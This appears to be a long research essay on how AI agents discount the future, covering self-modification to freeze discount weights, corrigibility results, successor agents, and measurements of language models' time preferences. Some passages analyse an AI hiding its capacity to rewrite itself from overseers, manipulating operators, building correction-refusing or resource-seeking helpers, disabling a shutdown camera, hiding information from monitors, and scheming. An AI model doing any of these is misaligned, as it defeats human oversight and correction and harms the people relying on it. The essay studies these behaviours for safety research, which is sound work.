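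In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent chooses between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Tuesday's self values these options at 16 and 15, so a fine of slightly more than 1 unit for taking the 16 would be enough to make it wait. Monday's self would pay up to 2 units for a guarantee that the agent will wait. But here the later self is worse off under the arrangement, so it has a reason to cancel the fine, and the threat works only if someone else enforces it.

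### Weakening a later self

If an AI system could not bind its later self in these ways, it might try to weaken that self instead. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce the later self's intelligence and resources, or withhold and corrupt its information. The later self would still share most of the earlier self's goals, and would know what the earlier self wanted and that it had been in a better position to decide. The later self might then follow the earlier self's instructions rather than risk a bad mistake by deciding for itself.

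In the example of 16 or 30 units, Tuesday's self gains only 1 unit by disobeying Monday's instruction to wait, because waiting for the 30 is worth 15 to it. Suppose the sabotage gives it a 10% chance of ending up with nothing whenever it relies on its own judgement. Taking the 16 is then worth 14.4 on average, which is less than 15, so it obeys.

Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this fails if the later self will face too many kinds of situation for the earlier one to give instructions in advance. It is also dangerous, because a weakened self may make poor decisions about things both selves care about, and people who rely on the system would suffer too. Changing the later self's weights would remove the disagreement without making it less capable.

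## What each scheme becomes when the agent can rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own program can directly change the weight its later selves give to each date. The obvious change is to attach its current weights to calendar dates and have every later self use them. The agent still learns and makes new plans, but the relative importance of any two dates stays the same.

### The argument for freezing

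Three premises lead to the conclusion that an agent will freeze its weights:

1. The agent predicts what each possible successor would do, including a rewritten version of itself, and judges the results by its present weights.
2. A successor that uses those same weights, attached to dates, does at least as well by them as any equally capable successor.
3. The change is free and has no side effects.

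The second premise holds because the frozen successor could follow any plan that another successor would follow. It picks the plan with the highest total by the present weights, so freezing is never worse than the alternatives. Freezing is strictly better if a later self would otherwise abandon that plan for one with a lower total by the present weights.

Before Tuesday, the agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example prefers 30 units on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the 16. On Monday it would give up as many as 2 units to freeze its weights, because it would then wait for the 30. If it freezes them on Tuesday instead, it takes the 16. Its later choices therefore follow the preferences it has when it first becomes able to freeze its weights.

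Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent with frozen weights keeps to its plans. The agent also has no reason to undo the change, because it judges that option by the same frozen weights.

Several people have reached this conclusion about particular agents. Demski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, suggested that a hyperbolic agent able to rewrite itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time, after which its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, called freezing the obvious approach, though he did not think it ideal. Vanessa Kosoy replied to him that it seems correct "by definition", because an agent designing a new agent will usually do best, by its own utility function, to give the new agent the same function. Miller and Yampolskiy added that an agent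 cannot prefer its later weights to its present ones. If it did, the later weights would already be its present weights, and it would be consistent.

The cited work covers hyperbolic curves and mixtures of discount rates. The same three premises also apply to deadlines and receding windows, which it does not cover.

### What happens to each scheme

| Before the change | After freezing | What the agent gains |
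|---|---|---|
| Exponential, power or no discounting | the same choices | nothing |
| Fixed deadline | the same deadline | nothing |
| Deadline that resets each episode | the current episode's deadline | nothing |
| Receding window of H steps | a single deadline at the end of the current window | it carries out its present plan |
| Hyperbolic | a hyperbola that flattens with time | it carries out its present plan |
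| Quasi-hyperbolic | exponential from the next step on | it carries out its present plan |
| Exponential, with a γ that developers will change | exponential with the present γ | it carries out its present plan |

**Hyperbolic weights.** Miller and Yampolskiy give the frozen curve as 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay and m is the time since the change. For an agent that counts in days, it has these consequences:

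| Days since the change | Cost of one more day's delay | Longest wait for a reward 1,000 times as large as an immediate one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 999 days |
| 10 | 8% | about 30 years |
| 100 | 1% | about 276 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 2,740 years |

An agent that never freezes its weights stays in the first row. Freezing them removes the inconsistency, but it also loosens the limit on the agent's concern for the future, and increasingly so as time passes. The agent wanted this when it made the change, because on day 0 the difference between day 100 and day 101 already looked tiny. But people who relied on the agent always preferring quick rewards would lose that protection. An agent that faces an unknown but constant hazard follows the same flattening curve without rewriting itself, because it learns from its own survival.

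**Quasi-hyperbolic weights.** After the agent rewrites itself, the extra penalty β applies equally to every later step, so only the per-step factor δ affects its choices. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the agent used to demand about twice as much reward to wait one step. From the step after the rewrite, it demands only 1% more reward to wait one step.

**Receding windows.** In the waiting task, a naive agent that freezes its weights at step 1 stops at the end of its first window instead of waiting forever. But every weight after that window is zero, so an agent that would always have looked H steps ahead now has no preferences about anything after its first H steps. An agent with a window of one step gains nothing by freezing, because it does not care what its later selves do.

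**A discount factor that someone else will change.** In the example of the AI whose developers raise its half-life from one day to ten on day 30, the AI loses 12.5 units from the change, measured by its day-29 weights. It would therefore give up as much as 12.5 units to freeze its half-life at one day first, which would keep it short-sighted. If the developers were planning to shorten the half-life instead, the AI would have the same reason to keep the longer one.

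#### Two kinds of reward

In Armstrong's model, freezing can nearly eliminate something the agent used to care about. The agent, a simplified person, has a long-term reward and a short-term one, such as the pleasure of food. It discounts both exponentially, the short-term one much faster, and restarts both discounts at every step. It therefore makes sensible long-term plans but drops them when a pleasure is soon available.

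Suppose γ is 0.99 for the long-term reward and 0.9 for the short-term reward. If the agent freezes its weights, a unit of short-term reward ten steps later counts for only about 39% as much as a unit of long-term reward at the same step. After 50 steps, it counts for less than 1% as much. Before the change, immediate units of the two rewards always counted equally. Armstrong describes this as almost entirely destroying one of the agent's sources of reward.

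He considers two alternatives. The first is to give both rewards the same γ, which would make the agent consistent. But if that γ were 0.99, a steady stream of pleasure would be worth 100 instead of 10 and would dominate the agent's long-term plans much more than before. The second is to observe the agent's typical mix of work and pleasure and design a new reward that produces roughly the same mix more efficiently.

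Kosoy's reply explains well what the agent itself would choose, but it does not settle what someone else should choose on a person's behalf. The self that exists on the day of the change has no obvious right to decide how much every later self may enjoy food.

### How the agent judges the change

The first premise requires the agent to use its present weights and to foresee how a change would affect its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on these two conditions by comparing three kinds of agent that can rewrite their utility functions, which assign a number from 0 to 1 to each step.

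| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whose behaviour it predicts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have later | its present policy's, even after a change | rewrites its utility function to give the maximum always |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present policy's, even after a change | is indifferent to rewriting itself |
| Realistic | its present one | its actual successor's | makes only harmless changes |

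In one example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function by typing a command. A hedonistic agent sets the function to 1 for every outcome and then has no reason to win. A realistic agent predicts that its successor would play badly after such a change. Its current utility function rewards winning, so it leaves the function alone, even if the designers have not penalised self-modification.

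All three agents use the same fixed γ, so the paper does not cover an agent that rewrites its discounting, but the distinctions between them carry over to that case. A hedonistic agent that could edit γ would raise it from 0.99 to 0.999 because a steady reward of 1 per step would then add up to 1,000 instead of 100. An ignorant agent resembles a naive one in assuming that its later selves will carry out its present plan, so it sees no benefit in freezing its weights and no danger in scrambling them. The freezing argument applies only to realistic agents, which correspond to sophisticated ones.

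A realistic agent with exponential weights can preserve its goals most easily by leaving its program alone. A hyperbolic agent that does the same will acquire different preferences, because its program restarts the discount curve for each successive self. The same concern for present goals therefore gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

#### Where the proofs need exponential weights

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. The paper allows general discount weights earlier on but uses a constant discount factor γ for this proof, because that makes the value of a policy easy to write down step by step.

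Hibbard assumes, for contradiction, that the agent would do better by switching to some other policy. Subtracting the present step's utility from both sides of the comparison and dividing by γ shows that the other policy would also be better from the next step on, as the next self judges it. But the next self picks the best policy available, so no other policy can be better.

With hyperbolic weights, the present self's remaining weights are not proportional to the next self's. A policy can therefore be better by one self's weights and worse by the other's, so the contradiction disappears and the agent may have a reason to rewrite itself.

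Hibbard also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, each policy it adopts acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent reaches. Their result requires every future step to have some weight, so that a harmful change can never tie with a harmless one.

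#### Agents that make small mistakes

A perfect optimiser notices even a tiny loss, but a real agent may not. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that discount exponentially and choose actions whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps in which such an agent could rewrite itself, the value it may have lost from then on is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

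the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ).

The second quantity is everything the agent could have earned from then on. With ε = 0.01, the loss can reach this limit after about 920 steps if γ = 0.99, but after only about 67 if γ = 0.9. At the start, the agent with γ = 0.9 values a reward 66 steps away at less than a thousandth of an immediate one. It values everything it could earn from then on at less than 0.01, so it can overlook a change that would lose it all of those rewards.

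So a short half-life, which a designer might choose for safety, can make an agent careless about what it turns into. Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that such agents will usually deteriorate this fast. They also found that a slightly wrong discount factor γ does not cause this problem on its own, because an agent that optimises perfectly with it has the same worst-case loss whether or not it can rewrite itself.

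#### Agents that leave themselves out of the model

A designer can also prevent the agent from predicting how it will replan later. The short-horizon agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* builds a new model of the next N steps each time it acts and finds the best plan within that model. The model includes what the agent has learned about its environment, but not how the agent's own computer will replan at the next step, even if the agent has data from which it could learn this.

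Such an agent is naive by design. Within each model its plan goes ahead as intended, so it sees no conflict that freezing its window would resolve, and the window keeps moving. The agent could still alter the window by accident if it is stored in editable code. The paper lists three ways an agent might unintentionally damage its own safety mechanisms, and the same accidents could affect the window: while pursuing an unrelated aim, because of an error in its learned model, or through a random exploratory action.

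### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an inconsistent AI might not freeze its weights, or might wait before doing so.

The first is that its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function. This may not be enough, because an agent that cannot edit itself may still be able to build a helper with frozen weights. Tětek and colleagues mention other indirect routes, such as manipulating the people who operate the agent or influencing the development of a later AI.

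An agent may also dislike the change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but is unhappy when such a person puts strangers before family. Removing the unhappiness might improve the marriage, but the person might feel that no longer minding neglect by someone they love would change too much of who they are. An agent with several goals could likewise accept some inconsistency to keep them all.

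An agent that can bind or weaken its later selves may not need to change its weights. Freezing has an advantage over binding them to a particular plan, because a frozen successor can respond to situations the earlier self did not foresee.

An AI might also put off rewriting itself. While it is still under human control, it might hide its ability to do so, to avoid alerting people that it could depart from the purposes they gave it. A very powerful AI might want to start collecting resources before it spends even a few nanoseconds changing its preferences, because the universe is expanding and each nanosecond of delay puts some resources permanently out of reach.

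Waiting is risky for the self that waits, since a later self would freeze different weights. But an agent that foresees its later choices may still leave the change until the last moment. Suppose the 16 units will be available on day 10 and the 30 on day 11, and freezing takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. On day 9, the change is worth 2 units to the agent, so it will make the effort. Every earlier self knows this and leaves the change to day 9, since later effort counts for less. Until then, the agent would look like an ordinary hyperbolic discounter to anyone who examined it.

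#### Keeping track of time

The last of the six reasons comes from relativity. The frozen weight 1/(1 + t + m) depends on m, the time since the change, and clocks moving at different speeds measure different values of m. Suppose an agent that counts in years freezes its weights and sends a copy of itself on a fast journey. If 100 years pass at home and 10 on the ship, one more year's delay lowers the weight by about 1% for the agent at home and about 8% for the copy. The two started with identical preferences and now disagree about how long to wait. Two exponential agents would still discount by the same percentage per year on their own clocks.

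A hyperbolic agent that has frozen its discounting has to know how long ago it did so. If an ordinary fault reset its counter to zero, its steep preference for immediate rewards would return, and it would abandon its plans.

Anchored weights can also give an agent a reason to seek time travel into the past. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes an agent that discounts at 10% a year from a fixed date and gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible. After about 70 years, a reward counts for about a thousandth as much as it would have at the start, so by the agent's own weights, its best course may be to look for a way back. A commenter objected that the relevant figure is the chance that another hour of research would succeed, which may be far smaller than the chance that time travel is possible. The objection seems right, though a steep enough discount would eventually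 make up for even a very small chance.

The post suggests that people regularly reset the agent's weights so that past dates count for little, and compensate the agent so that it does not resist. It adds that the agent could still create helpers to serve its current weights. An agent that did this because it expected a reset would freeze its weights in another system instead of in itself.

#### When other agents react

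The argument for freezing also assumes that nobody else responds to the agent's weights. Miller and Yampolskiy discuss a point made in 2008 by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that AI systems will generally try to preserve their utility functions, but with exceptions. An agent vulnerable to blackmail might do better if it visibly gave itself a strong dislike of paying than if it kept exactly its present preferences, because nobody would then bother to threaten it.

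Discount weights can matter in the same way. In a negotiation where delay hurts both sides, an agent that others know to be patient can often hold out for a better deal. An impatient agent might therefore give itself more patient weights purely to get a better deal. If other agents can inspect its program, the best successor as judged by its present weights may have different weights.

### Adopting the later selves' preferences

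Demski describes a second way to resolve the inconsistency, in which the present self accepts its later selves' preferences instead of making them conform to its own. He suggests that people who try to "live in the present" do something like this, because they accept that they will always discount steeply. In the extreme case, only the present moment counts. He suspects that people can settle on almost any discount factor between that extreme and great patience.

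For a hyperbolic curve with κ = 1, the two solutions produce very different agents. Each later self will value a reward one day away half as much as an immediate one. If the present self accepts this judgement for every pair of neighbouring days, its weights become 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is exponential discounting with a half-life of one day. This agent would wait about ten days for a reward 1,000 times as large as an immediate one, while the frozen agent would wait at least 999 days.

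A designer who wants both consistency and a tight limit should therefore prefer the exponential version, but the agent has no reason to choose it. If the 16 and the 30 units are due on days 10 and 11, the agent values them on day 0 at about 1.5 and 2.5. The exponential successor would take the 16, so the agent would lose about 1 unit, as valued on day 0, by creating it. The designer would have to install the exponential weights from outside, ideally before the agent could freeze its own.

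Demski was writing about people, and offered his idea as a guess about why hyperbolic discounting seems to fade as they grow up. He thought the discomfort of contradicting themselves might push them towards consistency. In the comments he conceded that the evidence he had seen pointed to little or no inconsistent discounting in the first place, although he found this hard to believe. His second solution also requires a desire for consistency for its own sake, whereas Miller and Yampolskiy's agent cares about consistency only as a means to what it already wants.

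Some agents with non-exponential discounting do not need to change anything. The philosopher Craig Callender argues that such discounting is often rational, and that people should ask which conditions make it so before trying to correct it. For example, an agent that discounts this way because its foresight is poor would do worse if it froze its current weights. Its later selves will see the options more clearly, and the frozen weights would make them ignore part of what they had learned.

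### Successors that outlive a deadline

Neither an exponential agent nor an agent with a fixed deadline gains anything by changing its weights. The exponential agent also has a reason to keep them, because a successor with different weights would, in some situations, lose rewards that the agent cares about. The agent with a deadline has this reason only for the steps before the deadline, because it does not care what its successors want afterwards.

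Suppose the deadline is step 10, and at step 9 the agent has to hand its last task to one of two programs. The cautious program earns a reward of 1 and then switches itself off. The ambitious program earns 1.01 and then keeps acquiring resources for its own purposes. The agent chooses the ambitious program for the extra 0.01, however much damage that program will do after step 10.

The deadline does offer some protection. If the ambitious program spent part of step 10 preparing for the future and so earned only 0.99, the agent would choose the cautious one. A successor with long-term aims often has a reason to prepare early, and doing so reduces the reward the agent cares about. The protection fails if the successor's long-term aims take effect only after the deadline, or if the successor is so capable that it earns more even while preparing.

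Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a similar result about an agent with a shutdown button. Their design makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. If someone does, a correction raises or lowers the agent's expected utility to what it would have been without the press. The agent therefore has no reason to give up anything to prevent or cause a press.

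It also has no reason to build machines that obey the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Software that ignores the button works slightly better, by 0.01 units, but makes a shutdown worse by 1,000 units. The correction for a press then rises by 1,000.01, so the agent gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent accepts any such gain, no matter how small it is or how much harm a shutdown would then do. For the agent with a deadline, the same conclusion follows directly from the zero weights.

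A receding window creates the same problem when the agent freezes it. Successors that act alike until the window ends are equally good by the present weights. One does nothing afterwards, another starts a new window, and a third begins working towards a goal a thousand years away. Any small advantage within the window decides which one the agent chooses. An agent that works in episodes can choose a successor in the same way during every episode.

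An exponential agent is never completely indifferent to the future, but over long delays it comes close. With a half-life of ten steps, a gain of 0.01 units now outweighs a loss of about ten trillion 500 steps later.

#### Making successors inherit the limit

The designer can try to make the agent care about its successors' limits before the deadline arrives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does this for a different property, willingness to accept corrections. Its agent has γ = 0, so it cares only about its immediate reward. That reward is a prediction of the long-term value an action would bring if the agent refused all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent can therefore work towards distant results with no reason to protect its goal from change.

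This agent might still build helpers that refuse corrections, because those that accept them may take more resources to train and may be less useful to it, since someone could change their goals. Hudson adds a penalty for creating helpers that refuse corrections, larger than the most the agent could gain from them. He also lets the agent reject corrections to its helpers and to all their descendants. Helpers that accept corrections are then as useful to the agent as any others, and the bonus leads it not to reject those corrections.

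The same kind of penalty could make an agent pass its deadline on to its successors. In the example of the two programs, any penalty above 0.01 for choosing a successor without the deadline would be enough, as long as the agent received it by step 10. The successor would need the same penalty in its own reward, or it could build a helper with no deadline.

Hudson's proof assumes a known list of actions that create unacceptable helpers. He notes that in practice someone would have to define what counts as a helper and which actions create one, and that an agent with a lot to gain from such helpers will also give up a lot to create them in some way the list does not cover. His experiments, in small grid worlds, tested whether an agent accepts its own shutdown or a new goal, and did not involve helpers.

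## How trained language models weigh the future

A designer who builds an agent from scratch can write its discount weights into the program. Nobody does this for a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude. If such a model weighs the future in a regular way, it learned to do so in training, and researchers have to infer the discount weights from its choices. Most researchers have done this by asking questions about money.

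### Discount curves and interest rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000, for example, the weight for that delay would be 1/2.

A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. The shape of a curve doesn't show how much weight a model gives the future, so these fits don't establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models give it considerable weight. A hyperbola with κ = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1/61, while an exponential curve that falls by 5% a year gives it 0.77. Mazeika and colleagues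 also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the trend covers only the remaining models.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) used smaller sums and much finer steps. They asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the trials, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or half-lives of about 18 and 6 years.

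An exponential discounter would show the same rate at every delay, and a hyperbolic one would show a rate that keeps falling. The models differ:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

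GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus come close to exponential discounting. GPT-4o, which had a hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering*, doesn't look hyperbolic here. Its rate halves after the first month and then stays roughly level, whereas a hyperbola that matched its one-month rate would give about 12% at six months and one year, and 10% at five years.

A small fixed premium for the trouble of waiting would produce this pattern. Fish and colleagues suggest such a premium as an alternative to hyperbolic discounting. GPT-4o chose to wait a month for its $100 only if it got about $1.06 extra, whereas a rate of 6% a year would give 50 cents. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that the extra $5 wasn't worth the mental effort of keeping track of the payment.

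The results are fairly solid within this format. When Fish and colleagues told models which interest rate to use, every model tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the options were nearly equal in value. Adding any of 36 user names to the prompt made almost no difference. But the models were choosing for a user, and rates of 4% to 7% are close to what a financial adviser might assume. The answers could therefore reflect knowledge of interest rates rather than how the models would weigh their own aims.

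### Results that change with the method

Other ways of asking models give very different figures. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use on people. It has 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one later, and researchers use the answers to calculate a value of κ per day for the hyperbolic formula.

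| Respondent | κ per day | Delay that halves a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

By this measure the models discount five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a range of three to eight, but the figure of three comes from Qwen3-4B role-playing a heroin user.

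The models appear to discount the future less steeply than people do, but more steeply than the models tested in *EconEvals*. With κ = 0.0016, it would take about 58% more money to offset a one-year delay. For the Claude and Gemini models in *EconEvals*, it took between 4% and 13% more. The model versions and sums of money differ, but a gap this large suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of the models.

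Rios-Sialer and colleagues found an even larger gap within one model. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model would switch. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with an average κ of 0.076, about 30 times its questionnaire result. The median was 0.018, slightly above the human figure.

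When the model reasoned before answering, it switched on only ten questions, and some of its choices fit no discount curve. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, though it had mentioned inflation when offered less for the same wait. Playing a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and it gave nearly the same reasons for wanting the money now in both cases.

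Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same kind of disorder in several small open models. They offered the models sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days, and modelled the probability of waiting as a function of the delay and the extra payment. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of discounting. Most of the other models showed no normal pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer waits, but even its curve changed when it reasoned first.

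These failures may not carry over to the strongest models. In *EconEvals*, newer models generally gave more coherent answers, and GPT-5's choices fitted a single interest rate almost perfectly. For small models, though, it makes little sense to ask whether their discounting is exponential or hyperbolic before checking that they discount at all.

### Choosing before a deadline

An agent with a deadline should at least reject options that pay out too late. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this on 30 models, with 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. If the prompt sets a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

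The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose it in 95% to 100% of these cases. Most open models with about four billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time. With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B picked the ten-year payment in 82% of cases. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, picked that payment about half the time because it nearly always took whichever option came first. Swapping the order reversed its answer in at least 94% of pairs.

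Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed through a rule of thumb, choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years and the long-term one otherwise. But the correct answer also switches at ten years, because the larger sum arrives then. To distinguish the rule from real reasoning, they would need to move the larger payment to, say, year seven and see whether the models' switch moved with it. Their other evidence is that two smaller Claude models began to choose by position at horizons of 20 and 50 years. Both options pay out within those horizons, so this is better evidence of weak preferences than of how the models handle deadlines.

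The order of the options also distorts the models' apparent preferences when the prompt sets no horizon. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option every time when the short-term option came first, but only 23% of the time when the long-term option did, so its overall rate of 62% doesn't show a mild preference for waiting. GPT-5.4 depended less on order, but it chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months only 62.5% of the time. Waiting for the larger sum would return about 18% a year, far above the rate at which GPT-5 was willing to wait in *EconEvals*.

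Passing this test doesn't mean that a model has a deadline of its own, and neither does playing the coin game well, as some reasoning models did.

#### Changing a model's patience

Instructions can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that stressed the future and prompts that stressed the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. They also tended to favour later rewards when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

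Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This activity orders time horizons from seconds to centuries, even though the model's answers largely ignore a deadline of one to five years. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, but stronger interventions made the text worse. A developer might use such a method to make a model more short-sighted, but anyone else with access to the model's internals could reverse it.

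### The test that would show inconsistency

None of these experiments shows whether a model would abandon a plan, because the researchers presented all the options on a single occasion. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately. If GPT-4o adds up weighted rewards, its hyperbolic curve implies that its choices are not stationary, meaning that they would change if both rewards were delayed by the same amount. Halevy's experiment with students showed why non-stationary choices are different from changing one's mind as time passes.

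Tak and colleagues asked the questions needed to test stationarity directly. For example, they offered a choice between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, and another between $20 in two weeks and $25 in four. But the curve they fitted uses only the gap between the two payment dates, so it treats these as the same question.

To test consistency, a researcher has to offer a model the same choice, with the same sums and calendar dates, at two different times. The figures for GPT-4o imply that it needs about $102.50 in a year to give up $100 in six months, but about $103.25 in six months to give up $100 now. Suppose it can have $100 on 1 July or $103 on the following 1 January. If asked six months before 1 July, it should plan to wait for the $103, but if asked again on 1 July, it should take the $100. This prediction rests on small differences between estimated rates, and Fish and colleagues did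 not test it.

The second round of questions is arguably unnecessary. If a model's parameters stay fixed, and it sees neither the date nor its earlier answers, it must answer a given question the same way on any day, apart from chance. Its choices are therefore time-invariant, and by Halevy's result they must be inconsistent if they aren't stationary.

That argument is sound for a model without memory, but an agent that works on a project for weeks usually has notes on what it planned and can see the date. It might keep to a plan because it finds the plan in its notes, or drop the plan for reasons unrelated to discounting. The test therefore has to include the agent's memory and change only the date. The researcher could count departures from the plan, as Lamont and colleagues did for their simulated procrastinator. The researcher must also keep the order of the options balanced, or a model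 that always picks the first one will seem to change its choice.

### What behaviour can reveal

In experiments with money, the researcher sets the rewards and only has to infer how much weight the agent gives to later ones. When an agent acts in the world, nobody knows exactly what it finds rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines how much these methods can recover.

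The first example is a person who can join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising at the next step has a value of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

- A resolute agent, which keeps to its original weights, joins and exercises.
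- A naive agent joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

When someone declines to join, an observer can't tell whether they are a sophisticated agent that wants to be fit or one that gets little from exercise. The two would respond differently to an offer to bind them to the plan.

Skalse and Abate prove that the agent's rewards remain ambiguous even if the observer knows what kind of agent it is, which discount weights it uses, and how likely it is to take each action in every situation. In particular, the observer generally can't work out what the agent would do with different discount weights.

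For example, an agent that gives the next step a weight of 1/2 can either take 1.5 units now or start a project. Whether the project would bring 1 unit now or 2 units at the next step, the agent values it at 1, so it takes the 1.5 units in both cases. If the weight were 0.9, the agent would value the project at 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so it would start the project only in the second.

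The result holds in almost every environment with episodes of limited length, if the old and new weights differ after one step of delay. Developers who lengthen a system's horizon in stages may therefore be unable to tell what it will do next, even with complete records of its earlier behaviour.

If the observer doesn't know the discount weights either, still more explanations fit the agent's behaviour. A system that works for weeks towards a distant result may be patient, or it may be short-sighted and want that result very much. Observing the same agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. Offering it choices between known sums of money is an extreme version of this method, but it measures discounting only if the agent values money as the experimenter assumes, which is doubtful for a language model that will never receive any.

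### Training horizons and acquired horizons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Scheming AIs* why a model that earns reward only within a short episode won't necessarily care only about that episode. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model this way sets its horizon and makes measuring it unnecessary.

Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training actually pushes a model to do well. Training adjusts the model's parameters towards behaviour that earns more reward in that period, whatever the motive. Suppose a model learns to write reliable software in episodes lasting an hour. It might come to want good results within the hour, or reliable software in general, with no time limit. If both motives lead to the same work during the hour, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first motive over the second.

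Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop a longer horizon. It could acquire a long-term goal because goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. Or training could happen to produce a long-term goal that makes the model try hard to earn reward, because scoring well protects the goal from further changes. He calls a model with the second kind of goal a schemer, and he estimated a roughly 25% chance that training would produce one under conditions he thought fairly likely.

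Measurements of language models already show that a model can represent and weigh events much further away than the end of a training episode. No episode lasts close to five years, yet GPT-5 discounts a payment five years away at a steady 5% a year, which it presumably learned from text about money. This separates the two horizons only in a weak sense, because talking sensibly about the distant future is very different from acting for its sake.

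#### Optimising one step at a time

The *MONA* paper, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, offers the best evidence of what a short training horizon can achieve. In their method, the training signal for each step does not depend on what happens later as a result. To keep the agent useful, an overseer judges how helpful the step is likely to be in the long run and rewards it accordingly. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent is not rewarded for later consequences that the overseer failed to predict.

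They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy.
- A language model summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decides on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide the information in the summary.
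- An agent in a simple grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera triggers a shutdown. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes.

Each trick takes more than one step, and the early step earns reward only later. Agents trained with the one-step method did not learn the tricks. The experiments show that a short optimisation horizon can keep training from reinforcing a strategy whose reward comes later. They did not measure what goals the agents would pursue in a new situation, where a goal learned for other reasons might extend further into the future. The method also relies on the overseer not to approve the first step of a harmful plan.

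#### Looking for long-term goals

A model that acquired a long-term goal might also try to pass it on to later models. Tětek and colleagues count influencing the development of a later AI as an indirect way for an agent to modify itself. If a model's choices in training affect the next version's goals, it could use those choices to preserve its own. The reward for a single episode would give it no reason to do so.

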